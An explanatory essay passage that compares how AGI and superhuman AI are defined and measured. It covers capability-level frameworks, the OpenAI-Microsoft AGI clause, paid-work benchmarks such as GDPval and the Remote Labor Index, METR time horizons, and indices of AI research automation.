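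Kasirzadeh and Gabriel propose six grades, starting at G.0 for no ability. AlphaGo gets G.1 because it does one task, and Waymo's self-driving car gets G.2 because it does a family of related tasks. G.3 is for several different domains, G.4 for most human cognitive domains and G.5 for all of them. The objection is sound, but this scale only partly answers it, because G.3 covers any system that handles more than a couple of domains but fewer than half. ChatGPT-3.5 and the later Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools therefore get the same grade. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also don't explain how to count domains, and they accept that their scales still need a consistent way of measuring.

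Morris and colleagues rate autonomy on a separate scale from 0, where a human does everything, to 5, where the AI acts alone. At level 1 the AI is a tool, like a translation app pointed at a sign. At level 2 it is a consultant that takes on a substantial job, such as summarising documents, but only when asked. At level 3 the person and the AI collaborate as equals, and at level 4 the AI leads while a person gives guidance or does some smaller tasks. More capable systems make higher levels possible, but people still choose which level to use. For example, someone learning to drive needs a car at level 0 even if perfect self-driving cars exist.

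This departs from OpenAI's charter, which requires AGI to be "highly autonomous". On the DeepMind scales, a system that does nothing until someone asks it a question could still be an Expert AGI. Morris and colleagues also assume that an agent at level 5, the top of the autonomy scale, behaves as people intend without constant supervision, so an agent that acted alone and behaved badly would have no obvious place on the scale.

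### Ten domains from intelligence testing

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". Its list of abilities comes from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which most modern intelligence tests draw on. Psychologists derived the theory from about a century of test results using factor analysis, a statistical method that finds groups of tests on which the same people tend to do well. The theory arranges abilities in a hierarchy, with general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and processing speed below it, and dozens of narrow abilities below those. Kevin McGrew, one of the theory's main developers, co-wrote the paper.

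The definition has ten domains, each worth 10% of the total, and a score of 100% means AGI. Hendrycks and colleagues graded two models:

| Domain | A sample task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the warranty period in a document | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Work out a probability with dice | 4 | 10 |
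| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip around fixed dates and flights | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Add a number to a list, then reverse the list | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Recall the topic of yesterday's conversation | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List as many uses of a pencil as possible | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Say which flat shape folds into a cube | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Transcribe a talk | 0 | 6 |
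| Speed | Copy out as much text as possible in a minute | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

Each domain's score is the sum of marks for narrower abilities. GPT-5 scored 6 for auditory processing, with 4 out of 4 for recognising speech and 2 out of 3 for the quality of its voice. It got no marks for telling speech sounds apart, keeping a rhythm or judging music. It got 4 out of 6 for producing ideas and words fluently from memory, but 0 out of 4 for avoiding made-up facts.

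For these scores, Hendrycks and colleagues describe the tasks and give examples instead of supplying a fixed set of questions, and they leave people to grade a system by hand with the best tests available at the time. This makes it harder for a developer to raise the score by training on the answers, particularly if the grader also rephrases the questions. But two careful graders can reach different totals. Hendrycks and colleagues accept this and suggest that readers judge whether a grader was reasonable. Many of the subskills are worth only one or two points, so several disagreements in the same direction could move the total noticeably.

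The 57% score is now mainly of historical interest. Hendrycks and colleagues' project page gives scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review from April 2026, cites the same two. Nobody seems to have published a score for a model released in 2026. A newer model would almost certainly score higher in at least one domain. GPT-5 got only half marks for induction, which means working out a hidden rule from examples, and models have since come close to saturating ARC-AGI-2, which tests that skill. A newer model's score for long-term memory is much harder to predict.

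### Long contexts and search in place of memory

GPT-5 scored zero for memory storage, even though chatbots can discuss a 300-page document. Hendrycks and colleagues explain that a chatbot does this by using one ability to make up for the lack of another, which they call a "capability contortion". The ability it uses is its context window, the stretch of text it can take in at once, which they class as working memory. Programmers paste whole codebases into the window so that the model seems to know a project, but it hasn't learned the project, and someone has to supply everything again in a new session.

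They make a similar argument about search. A model that often gets facts wrong gives better answers when it can look them up. In their view, this hides the fact that the model still can't reliably recall what it learned in training and has no private store of experience that grows as it works. They suggest that real long-term memory might be an added module that keeps adjusting the model's parameters in response to experience.

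Two graders could score the same system differently depending on whether they care how it remembers. Suppose an assistant writes notes to a file after each conversation and reads them before the next, and on Thursday it correctly reports what its user asked for on Monday. Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, including its built-in tools, and they deliberately take no position on how memory works. They would measure how much the assistant remembers, for how long and how accurately, so it might do well. A grader who followed Hendrycks and colleagues closely could give it a low mark, on the grounds that looking things up in a file isn't an integrated memory.

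An experiment could settle the factual part of this disagreement. Hendrycks and colleagues claim that long contexts take a lot of computation, overload the model's attention and fail on work that builds up over days or weeks. Testers could give the note-taking assistant a month-long job alongside human employees. If it still knew the job as well as they did at the end, the workaround would not be hiding much of a weakness. If it got worse as the notes piled up, the one-week test would have been misleading.

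The ARC-AGI-3 results are some evidence for both sides. GPT-6 Astra did much worse when it could carry forward only its own notes, but with its developer's software it regained nearly all of the lost performance without any change to its parameters. The results don't settle the claim about weeks, because a game is much shorter than a month's work.

### One profile, several totals

GPT-5's overall result depends heavily on how its ten scores are combined. Their mean is 5.7 out of 10, or 57%. Their geometric mean (the tenth root of their product) and their minimum are both 0, because one of the scores is 0. GPT-5 scores above half marks in five domains (knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, reasoning and hearing) and below half marks in the other five, so it would narrowly fail a rule that required more than half marks in most domains.

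Adding the ten scores together lets full marks in mathematics make up for having no long-term memory. Hendrycks and colleagues compare a mind to an engine limited by its weakest parts, a comparison that fits the lowest score better than the total they chose. They warn that the total can mislead, because a system with 90% overall and zero for memory storage would have a kind of amnesia. They therefore recommend publishing the ten scores with the total, but people who quote the framework often give only the total.

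The geometric mean has the opposite problem. If a grader gave GPT-5 a single mark for memory storage, its mean would rise from 57% to 58%, but its geometric mean would jump from 0 to about 49%. One debatable answer in the weakest domain would count for more than all of GPT-5's progress over GPT-4 in the other nine domains.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, tries to avoid both problems by averaging over many rules. He uses the family of generalized means,

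M(p) = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + s₁₀^p) / 10)^(1/p)

where each s is a domain score between 0 and 1, and p sets how far strengths can make up for weaknesses. At p = 1 this is the ordinary mean. As p falls towards 0 it approaches the geometric mean, and at p = −1 it is the harmonic mean, which the weakest scores dominate. Fourati takes the average of M(p) as p runs from −1 to 1. GPT-5 then scores 24% and GPT-4 scores 7%.

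| Rule | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 27% | 57% |
| Fourati's average of rules | 7% | 24% |
| Geometric mean | 0% | 0% |
| Minimum | 0% | 0% |
| Domains above half marks | 2 of 10 | 5 of 10 |

Fourati's own table gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of 16% instead of 0. This is because he replaces every zero with one in a million, to stop the formula from breaking down when p is negative. The replacement looks harmless, but the tenth root turns a millionth into about a quarter. Replacing the zero with one in a thousand would have given a geometric mean of about 31%, and one in a billion about 8%, so the 16% mostly reflects the choice of replacement. The 24% is much less sensitive and would fall only to about 22% if the zero stayed a zero. (He also starts from a total of 58%, a point above the published figure, which makes little difference.)

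The 24% depends far more on the range of p. For half of that range, any system with a single zero scores zero or close to it. A system with full marks in nine domains and none in the tenth would get 90% by the ordinary mean but a little under 40% by Fourati's measure. Whether that's too harsh depends on which ability is missing. A system that couldn't reason at all would do almost everything badly, but one that couldn't keep a beat or compare two musical notes would still be useful for nearly all tasks.

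Fourati defends his measure by noting that 24% is closer than 58% to GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, which were 10% and 18% in two configurations. This is weak support because one figure is a percentage of puzzles solved and the other is an average of averages, so there's no reason they should agree. The resemblance also depended on when the comparison was made, since ARC-AGI-2 scores passed 90% within a year and no one showed that AI had become that much more balanced.

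Under all these rules, the overall score is 100% only if each of the ten scores is 100%. So if AGI means full marks, as Hendrycks and colleagues define it, the choice of rule doesn't affect whether a system is AGI, but it does affect how far away AGI seems. Depending on the rule, GPT-5 in 2025 was "more than halfway there" or "a quarter of the way there", and neither description predicts how long the rest will take. If someone lowered the bar to, say, 90%, the choice of rule could also affect whether a system qualifies as AGI.

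### A profile without a total

Burnell and colleagues' framework, which Google DeepMind published in March 2026, does not give a total score. Morris and Legg, who worked on the levels of AGI, also worked on this framework. It covers ten faculties, eight of them basic: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions, which include planning and holding back an impulse. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of the basic ones. For each faculty, the framework reports where a system ranks among the human participants.

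Burnell and colleagues propose a testing protocol that is stricter than hand grading. The tasks should be private, so that a system can't have seen the answers, and an independent party should audit both tasks and results. Each faculty needs several tasks in different formats, because a format can help or hurt a system for reasons unrelated to the faculty. People should take the same tasks, with the same instructions and response format. Every score should include an estimate of its uncertainty, because prompts vary in quality and tasks may measure the wrong thing.

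Even without an overall total, testers must combine the tasks within each faculty into one score, and Burnell and colleagues leave the method open. Their memory faculty covers knowledge of the world, memory for events, memory for skills, remembering to do things later, and forgetting what is out of date. If testers averaged these tasks, a language model that has vast general knowledge but remembers nothing from the day before could score above the human median on memory. Hendrycks and colleagues treat storing new memories as a separate domain, so the same model would score zero on it.

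The two lists of ten overlap only partly, although both draw on research into the human mind. Hendrycks and colleagues devote three of their ten domains to memory, while Burnell and colleagues devote one of their ten faculties to it. Planning is worth 1% of the first framework's total but is a central part of one faculty in the second. Theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people know and want, is worth 2% in the first, while the second has a separate faculty for social cognition. Speed is a full domain in the first, but the second leaves it out, partly because it depends on hardware and network connections, and recommends measuring it separately. A model that improved only at planning and theory of mind would hardly change its score on the first framework (2025) but might change its profile on the second (2026) a great deal.

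We can't see such a change yet, because Burnell and colleagues give example profiles only for hypothetical systems. As of December 2026, nobody seems to have published profiles of real ones. Google DeepMind is working with academics and running a prize contest to produce the missing tests.

### Which people set the standard

Suppose that one adult in five in a representative sample can do calculus, and that a system does calculus better than 40% of those who can. Burnell and colleagues would compare the system with the whole sample. It outperforms the 80% who can't do calculus and 40% of the 20% who can, for a total of 88%, which is far above the median. Morris and colleagues would compare it only with the people who can do calculus, which puts it at the 40th percentile, below the Competent level.

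Under the third framework, by Hendrycks and colleagues, a grader would check whether the system can solve the calculus problems that a well-educated adult should be able to solve, rather than compare it with an actual group of people. The grader would take off marks if the system often failed. The system therefore passes easily under one framework and narrowly fails under another, while its result under the third depends on the grader.

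The "well-educated adult" of the Hendrycks definition is also unusual. The sample questions include the shape of the sulfur tetrafluoride molecule, the role of Iran's Guardian Council and the use of contrapposto in ancient sculpture. Few university graduates could answer all of these and also do the mathematics and music tasks. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that full marks represent mastery of every area tested, which is much more than a degree requires, but they don't report what actual graduates score. Burnell and colleagues criticise earlier frameworks, including this one, for lacking a solid comparison with people. Without one, we can't tell how GPT-5's 57% compares with the score of a typical graduate, which might be 95% or 75%.

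Of the three frameworks, Morris and colleagues' has the most demanding comparison group, skilled adults, but its rule about breadth can be more lenient. A system might outperform 60% of skilled adults on 95% of cognitive tasks but remember nothing from one session to the next. It would be a Competent AGI under their definition if 95% counts as "most" and learning isn't compulsory. It could not be AGI under Hendrycks and colleagues' definition, because it would lose marks for memory storage. On Burnell and colleagues' profile, it would probably be below the human median in at least learning, and so fall short of the human range in that faculty.

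### Whether human categories fit machines

All three frameworks borrow their categories from the study of people, and a machine's abilities might not divide in the same way. Morris and colleagues raise this problem, and would allow tests from psychology into an AGI benchmark only after someone had checked that they suit computers, since many may not measure in a machine what they measure in a person. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* calls it surprising that AI researchers have debated general intelligence largely without consulting the literature on human testing, which already defines it. Hendrycks and colleagues do draw on that literature, but the evidence they cite for Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory comes from people.

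Their main reply is that humans are the only known example of general intelligence, so human abilities are the natural place to start. That is reasonable if the question is whether a machine matches people, because judging that requires a list of what people can do. It's less convincing as a defence of the particular tests. A person who can repeat a long string of digits in reverse probably has a good working memory, which also helps in following an argument. A language model has the digits in its context window, so reversing them may be no evidence that it can follow an argument.

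Burnell and colleagues concede more, saying that some human abilities probably won't matter for machines and that machines will probably have others that people lack. Some machines can already perceive the world by laser or produce an image directly. Reading also differs, since people take in text through their eyes or fingers, while a language model receives it as chunks of characters and doesn't have to make out letters. So Burnell and colleagues give text perception its own entry and ask that an AGI understand a text at least as well as a person who had to read it. They also avoid dividing memory into short-term and long-term, because that division describes the human brain and may not apply to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues include the division in their domains, and their criticism of long contexts depends on it.

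A test of whether a machine matches people can ignore abilities that only machines have. It is harder to tell whether a low score means the same for a machine as for a person. Burnell and colleagues expect that a system with a serious weakness in any of their ten faculties will be unable to do some real tasks that most people can do. They give plausible examples, such as a system that fails at long jobs because it can't plan, but they call the general claim a hypothesis and say that the studies to support it still need to be done. They also advise anyone deploying a system to test it on the actual work, whatever its scores on the ten faculties.

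## Tests based on paid work and time-consuming tasks

Researchers who test a system on paid work don't have to decide which mental abilities matter. If someone pays for a task, they value it, whatever mix of memory, planning and reasoning it takes, and a client can judge the result without a theory of intelligence. OpenAI's charter takes this approach by defining AGI in terms of "most economically valuable work". OpenAI's contract with Microsoft contained a version of that definition, and large sums once depended on it.

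### The employment test and the charter

In 2005 Nils Nilsson, one of the first AI researchers, proposed an "employment test" for human-level AI, based on whether machines could do the jobs that people do for pay. *What is AGI?* (2013), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes this as a harder test than having a robot enrol at a university and earn a degree. The sample jobs in Nilsson's lecture slides included computer programmer, financial examiner, receptionist and housekeeping cleaner. A chatbot without a body couldn't pass, because it couldn't do the cleaning.

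Nilsson argued that a machine with human-level intelligence would be able to do most of the tasks people do for pay. But a system that automates most paid work isn't necessarily general, because thousands of special-purpose programs could do that work between them. Nilsson therefore wanted systems that people could teach to do any of thousands of jobs, much as an employer trains a recruit. The charter doesn't require a system to learn, and because it refers to "systems" in the plural, a large enough collection of narrow programs might qualify.

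The charter also doesn't specify whether to measure "most" work by jobs, hours or wages. Suppose an economy has 60 cleaners and carers who earn $30,000 a year each and 40 office workers who earn $100,000 each, all working the same hours. A system that can do all the office work and nothing else covers 40% of the jobs and hours but 69% of the wages, so it does most of the work only if we measure by wages.

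"Economically valuable" is no easier to define. Looking after a child is paid work in a nursery but not at home. Work also loses most of its market value once a program can do it for almost nothing, and the people who used to do it move to other work. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) point out in *Remote Labor Index* that when electronic calculators replaced human calculators, those workers retrained for jobs that no calculator could do. A system that had mastered all the paid work of 2018 might therefore fail on a list drawn up ten years later, and the charter doesn't specify a date for the list.

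### The AGI clause

When Microsoft invested in OpenAI in July 2019, OpenAI announced that it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" and that Microsoft would be its preferred partner for selling them. The contract became public only in 2026, as an exhibit in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. According to *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026), it defines AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work". This repeats the wording of OpenAI's charter, including the vague "most" and "valuable", except that it uses the singular "system", which seems to rule out a collection of narrow programs.

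Until October 2025, OpenAI alone could decide that it had reached AGI, and Fortune (2025) says such a decision could have ended or changed Microsoft's rights. Futurism, citing the Wall Street Journal, says that OpenAI executives discussed declaring AGI by releasing a coding agent better than an advanced human programmer. Programming is only one occupation, so such an agent seems unlikely to have met the contract's definition. Some Microsoft executives reportedly considered the clause "arbitrary and unenforceable" from the start, but Microsoft signed in 2019 because it was so far behind on AI.

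In December 2024 the news site The Information reported, citing documents OpenAI had given investors, that OpenAI and Microsoft had agreed the year before on a profit threshold for AGI. Under the reported agreement, AGI would count as achieved only when OpenAI's systems were able to generate the maximum total profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion (quoted in Willison, 2026, *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*). The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* describes the profit criterion as an addition to the work-based definition rather than a replacement for it. Futurism's account uses a separate term for the profit criterion, "sufficient AGI".

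The companies' public statements about the partnership don't mention the $100 billion. The closest documentary support came out in court in May 2026. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026) reports that Microsoft's planning documents from early 2023 contained the $92 billion target. The sum is similar and the year is the same, but the target is for one investor's return and isn't a criterion for AGI.

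Profit is a poor measure of generality. A company with a narrow but indispensable product could earn $100 billion, and a company with a fully human-level system might earn little if four competitors had one too. The criterion is also less objective than it looks, because the reported wording concerns the *ability* to generate profits. Somebody would have had to forecast earnings and defend the forecast against a party that would lose money if it were accepted.

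On 28 October 2025, OpenAI (2025) announced that an independent expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI. Confirmation by the panel would have ended OpenAI's revenue-share payments to Microsoft and Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods, which otherwise ran to 2030. Microsoft's exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology also lasted only until AGI, but it would keep its rights to models and products through 2032 even if AGI came first.

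The announcement didn't define AGI, name any panel members or explain what evidence they would consider. Readers had to rely on paraphrases, which could change the standard. Fortune described OpenAI's definition as covering "cognitive tasks" that a system does "as well or better than a human". This version leaves out physical work and autonomy, and it only requires a system to match people, not outperform them. A panel could easily have accepted a system under Fortune's version that it would have rejected under the contract's.

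OpenAI (2026) said in a joint statement with Microsoft on 27 February 2026 that the contractual definition and the process for applying it were unchanged. On 27 April, OpenAI (2026) and Microsoft (2026) published amended terms. OpenAI's payments now continue through 2030, up to a total cap, "independent of OpenAI’s technology progress". Microsoft's licence for models and products still runs through 2032 but is no longer exclusive.

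Willison and The Verge both inferred that the AGI clause was dead, since neither OpenAI's post nor Microsoft's mentions AGI. The inference is good for the payments, which now depend on a date and a sum, and for the exclusivity, which has ended. The posts don't cover Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's research methods, so a verdict on AGI might conceivably still affect those.

Only a party with a stake in the result could apply the companies' first definition of AGI. OpenAI gained from an early declaration and Microsoft from a late one, so each had reason to distrust any standard that the other proposed. The new payment terms, at least, are ones that any accountant can check. OpenAI had other reasons to want a new deal, including the freedom to sell all its products through any cloud provider, so the change doesn't prove that the two sides gave up on defining AGI. But the announcement lists "greater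 predictability" as a benefit, and a clause that depended on AGI could hardly offer that.

The Musk trial didn't clarify the definition of AGI. The judge told the jury that "this isn't a technical case" and barred both sides from going into detail about the risks of AGI, according to The Information. Claims of AGI also have fewer consequences now. If OpenAI had formally declared AGI in November 2025, a panel would have had to examine the claim. By the time Brockman wrote of an "AGI era" in September 2026, the payments no longer depended on whether he was right.

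### GDPval

OpenAI has also tried to measure paid work directly. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) covers the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US gross domestic product. From each sector, it includes the occupations with the largest total wages, provided that at least 60% of their tasks, weighted by importance and frequency, are digital. The resulting 44 occupations together earn $3 trillion a year. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work. Each task has a request, often with reference files, and the finished product that the professional made, such as a spreadsheet, a slide deck or an engineering drawing.

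For a public subset of 220 tasks, other experts from the same occupation read the request and ranked two or more unlabelled products. Each comparison took more than an hour on average. The main score is the share of comparisons in which the grader judged the model's product at least as good as the professional's. In October 2025 Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 had the highest score, 47.6%, with GPT-5 at about 39%. The grading wasn't perfectly blind, since experts might have recognised a model by its style, and xAI's Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

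Experts also disagreed with each other, with two graders giving the same verdict 71% of the time. When Patwardhan and colleagues asked other experts to look again at tasks that GPT-5 had lost, 23% of the ratings favoured the model, while about 29% called its work bad or catastrophic. In many of the remaining cases, the model's work was usable but weaker than the professional's, so losses on GDPval vary widely in severity.

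Matching an expert's product is also different from saving the expert any work. On the public subset, a professional needed 404 minutes per task on average, and checking a model's attempt took 109 minutes. GPT-5 produced its attempt in about a ninetieth of the professional's time, or 4.5 minutes. Suppose the professional tries GPT-5 once, checks the result, and does the whole task from scratch if it isn't good enough, which at a 39% win rate happens 61% of the time. The expected time is

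4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 ≈ 360 minutes

so the professional works 1.12 times as fast as before, not 90 times. With the older GPT-4o, which won 12.5% of comparisons, using the model took longer than ignoring it. The calculation is harsh in assuming that nobody can repair a nearly finished draft, but lenient in leaving out the cost of serious mistakes.

### The Remote Labor Index

The Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI took their sample from freelance work instead. Mazeika and colleagues recruited 358 freelancers through the platform Upwork and bought examples of their past jobs. They added a few dozen projects from elsewhere and discarded many unsuitable ones, which left 240, including product designs, animations, architectural plans and games. Each project includes the brief, the input files and the professional's finished product.

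Three evaluators compare an AI agent's product with the professional's and decide by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned work. The automation rate is the share of projects on which the agent does at least as well as the professional. In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, reached 2.5%.

That is about six projects. Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed about five each and GPT-5 about four, so one lucky result could change the ranking. Ranking by money does change it, because GPT-5 earned $1,180 to Grok 4's $858 by completing projects that were worth more. Manus earned $1,720 of a possible $143,991, or 1.2%, which is about half the share of projects it completed. Whether "most" is measured by projects or money therefore affects real results as well as invented economies.

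Mazeika and colleagues report that evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time, compared with 71% for GDPval, but high agreement is expected when almost every project fails. Two people who each passed 3% of projects at random would agree about 94% of the time. The low scores are still believable, because many of the failures were obvious. About 18% of products involved corrupted files and 36% were incomplete, including an eight-second video for a client who had asked for eight minutes.

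### Why the two scores differ so much

| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Source of tasks | Professionals in high-wage, mostly digital occupations | Mostly past projects by freelancers |
| Median human time | 5 hours (public subset) | 11.5 hours |
| Graders | Experts who compare unlabelled products | Trained evaluators who know which product is the reference |
| Standard | At least as good as the professional's product | At least as good, and acceptable to a reasonable client |
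| GPT-5, October 2025 | About 39% | 1.7% |
| Best score, October 2025 | 47.6% | 2.5% |

These scores are over a year old, so they don't measure what models can do in December 2026. They are still useful for comparing the two tests, because both teams tested GPT-5 at about the same time and one score is more than 20 times the other.

Much of the difference probably comes from the kind of work tested. The Remote Labor Index has many projects in design, audio, video and 3D modelling, where an agent has to look at or listen to its own product to notice mistakes, and agents in 2025 were bad at that. They did well on writing, simple data graphics, logos and some sound editing. Mazeika and colleagues also excluded some work at which AI might have scored better, such as back-end programming, because evaluators couldn't easily judge it in a web browser. They describe GDPval's tasks as the kind that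 many professions share, such as writing and web search. That description is incomplete, since GDPval also includes engineering drawings and video, but GDPval does contain much more ordinary office work than the Remote Labor Index.

GPT-5 and competing models also won most often on GDPval tasks that took a professional less than two hours, and less often as tasks got longer. The median freelance project takes more than twice as long as the median GDPval task. GDPval's prompts also give the full context. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut the prompts to 42% of their original length, leaving out details such as where to find the data, GPT-5 did worse.

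Differences in grading may also explain some of the gap. An evaluator who knows which product is the professional's may judge the other more harshly, and an expert forced to rank two mediocre reports may prefer the machine's. Nobody seems to have measured this effect by having GDPval's experts grade the freelance projects blind. But so many files were corrupted or unfinished that blind grading wouldn't have raised the 2025 scores to anywhere near 39%.

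A perfect score on both tests wouldn't be enough to meet the definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter. Neither test includes physical work or work that depends on talking to clients and colleagues. GDPval also leaves out tasks that need a lot of unwritten knowledge or an employer's own software. Lawyers spend much of their week on work that the tests exclude, so a system could draft every document as well as a lawyer and still be unable to take over the job.

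### How METR measures a time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes skilled humans. It reports each model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes at a stated success rate. Most of the tasks come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, where a program can often check whether an attempt succeeded.

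METR first has skilled people do the tasks and records how long they take. For each task, it takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which limits the effect of one very slow person. If two people succeed in two hours and eight hours, for example, the task counts as a four-hour task. When METR has no successful attempt to time, it estimates how long the task would take. The people usually haven't seen the particular code before, so an employee who knew it well might finish much sooner.

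The model then attempts every task, usually several times. METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve for the probability of success, against the logarithm of the human time. One way to write it is

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where t is the human time for a task, p(t) is the model's chance of success, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. At t = h, the fraction t/h is 1 and the chance is exactly one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. For the 80% horizon, METR reads off the length at which the same curve passes through 0.8.

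Suppose a model has h = 2 hours and b = 1. It succeeds on half of two-hour tasks, a third of four-hour tasks and a fifth of eight-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon is 30 minutes. A second model with the same h but b = 2 has an 80% horizon of one hour, twice as long, although both models have the same 50% horizon. If an employer needed the first model to succeed 99 times out of 100, the curve would limit it to tasks of about 73 seconds, although a fitted curve isn't very reliable that far from its midpoint.

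A model with a two-hour horizon succeeds on half of the METR tasks that take a person two hours. The model itself may finish such a task in five minutes or run all night. The curve describes only METR's tasks, so the success rate may not hold for other work that takes a person two hours.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, a 50% horizon of 3.5 minutes. The horizon for GPT-5, from August 2025, was 214 minutes, though METR later made a correction to its method that lowered recent models' values by up to 20%. Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, reached about 12 hours, and METR put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at "at least 16 hours" in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026). Forecasters often extrapolate this rise, but the horizons of the newest models are hard to measure.

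METR considers any value above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. To estimate the length at which a model succeeds half the time, testers need tasks both shorter and longer than that length, including many that the model fails. Once a model completes most of the longest tasks, the estimate is close to or beyond the length of those tasks, and a few results can change it by many hours. METR also described its figures for GPT-5.6 Sol, from June 2026, as not robust. The last value that can be used as an ordinary estimate is therefore about 12 hours, for Opus 4.6, and the figure for Mythos Preview is only a lower bound. By early October METR doesn't seem to have published a horizon for GPT-6 Astra.

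Longer tasks would let these tests measure more capable systems, but they are expensive. Timing five people on a 40-hour task takes 200 hours of skilled work, and more if some give up. A month-long task would also require decisions that GDPval avoids by using detailed prompts, such as whom to ask for missing information and when to change the plan.

### AI research as the test occupation

OpenAI's leaders have increasingly chosen a goal that covers only one occupation, AI research. Altman called AGI "not a super useful term" in August 2025. According to The Decoder, he and Pachocki later said that they wanted a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028, and that they would decide then what counts as one rather than look for a definition of AGI that pleases everybody. Restricting the goal to one occupation removes the question of which work counts, but choosing the definition at the end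 lets OpenAI judge its own success, as did the definition in its contract that it alone could apply.

In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI announced that by its own measurements it had reached an earlier stage, the "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that works under human direction on well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people still set the research priorities. The definition is fairly clear but doesn't specify how much direction is allowed. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that people had to intervene in over half of the successful agent tasks of four to eight hours. A system that needs this much help can still be very useful, but its success rate with human help doesn't show how often it would succeed alone.

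Anthropic tracks the same occupation with its R&D Automation Index. In September 2026 it reported that its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development work, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Leading is a much higher standard than writing code, and in *When AI builds itself* (2026), Anthropic had already credited Claude with over 80% of the code it merged in May.

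Anthropic acknowledges that it used its own models to make the ratings. Language models can recognise and favour their own output, as Panickssery, Bowman and Feng found in a 2024 paper that Patwardhan and colleagues cite. A constant bias would have inflated the February figure too, so it wouldn't explain a rise from under 1% to 26%. But the bias may have changed, particularly if a newer model did the rating or produced more of the work. People outside the company could check a random sample of the ratings.

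A rising share also doesn't show how many human researchers the model has replaced. Suppose researchers lead 100 projects and Claude leads none. If Claude makes it easy to start 35 small extra projects and leads all of them, its share by number of projects becomes 26%, even though researchers still lead 100. An index that weighted projects by their importance or by the human time they would have taken would give a lower figure if the new projects were minor. The extra work might still be valuable, but it isn't evidence that Claude can lead the original 100.

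AI agents look less capable when their finished research is judged. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on research questions from unpublished work for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 did all the engineering, but the researchers who had written the original papers rejected both results. Repeating one case with GPT-5.6 Sol gave a similar result. This is consistent with GPT-5's performance on GDPval's shortened prompts, where it struggled to work out necessary information that the prompts left out.

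The study covers only two papers, and its models are older than GPT-6 Astra. The judges knew the questions from their own work and may have preferred their own approach. The study is still more direct evidence on whether AI can do research independently than Anthropic's index or OpenAI's milestone, because both of those include human supervision. A larger study could have several experts grade human and AI papers on the same question without knowing which is which, as GDPval's graders did with office work.

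## Defining and testing superhuman AI

To test AI on paid work, researchers need a professional whose work sets the standard and experts who can judge the AI's work. Both become hard to find if the AI is better than every professional. To show that an AI is superhuman, researchers therefore need other evidence, and they first have to say which humans it is supposed to outperform.

### Better than whom

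The best-known definition of superintelligence comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) defines it as any intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". This doesn't specify which humans. His 1998 paper was more exact, requiring an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". Level 5 in *Levels of AGI* also requires a system to beat everyone, but by no particular margin. A system that narrowly beat the champion in every field would therefore reach Level 5 without being a superintelligence in Bostrom's sense. The forecasters at the AI Futures Project likewise treat matching top experts and superintelligence as separate milestones.

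Other descriptions compare AI with an organisation. In *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), three of OpenAI's leaders imagined systems that exceed experts in most domains and "carry out as much productive activity as one of today's largest corporations". The second criterion is partly about quantity, since a developer might meet it by running a million copies of a system no better than a good employee. Bostrom calls this collective superintelligence and distinguishes it from a single mind that thinks better than ours. Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI by comparison with one well-educated person, and explicitly exclude both an "economy-level AI" and a "superhuman aggregate" of what educated people collectively know.

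People use "superhuman" to describe AI that outperforms the median person, the best person, or all people together. Suppose a quiz has 1,000 questions. The median person answers 300 correctly, the best person alive answers 850, and for 995 of the questions at least one person knows the answer. A system that scores 400 outperforms the median person, and one that scores 900 also outperforms the best person, but both fall well short of the 995 that all people together could answer.

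However, a single expert can be a harder opponent than all people together. In 1999 Garry Kasparov won a chess game against more than 50,000 people who voted on their moves over the internet. Pooling knowledge helps most when people know different things and can tell who is right.

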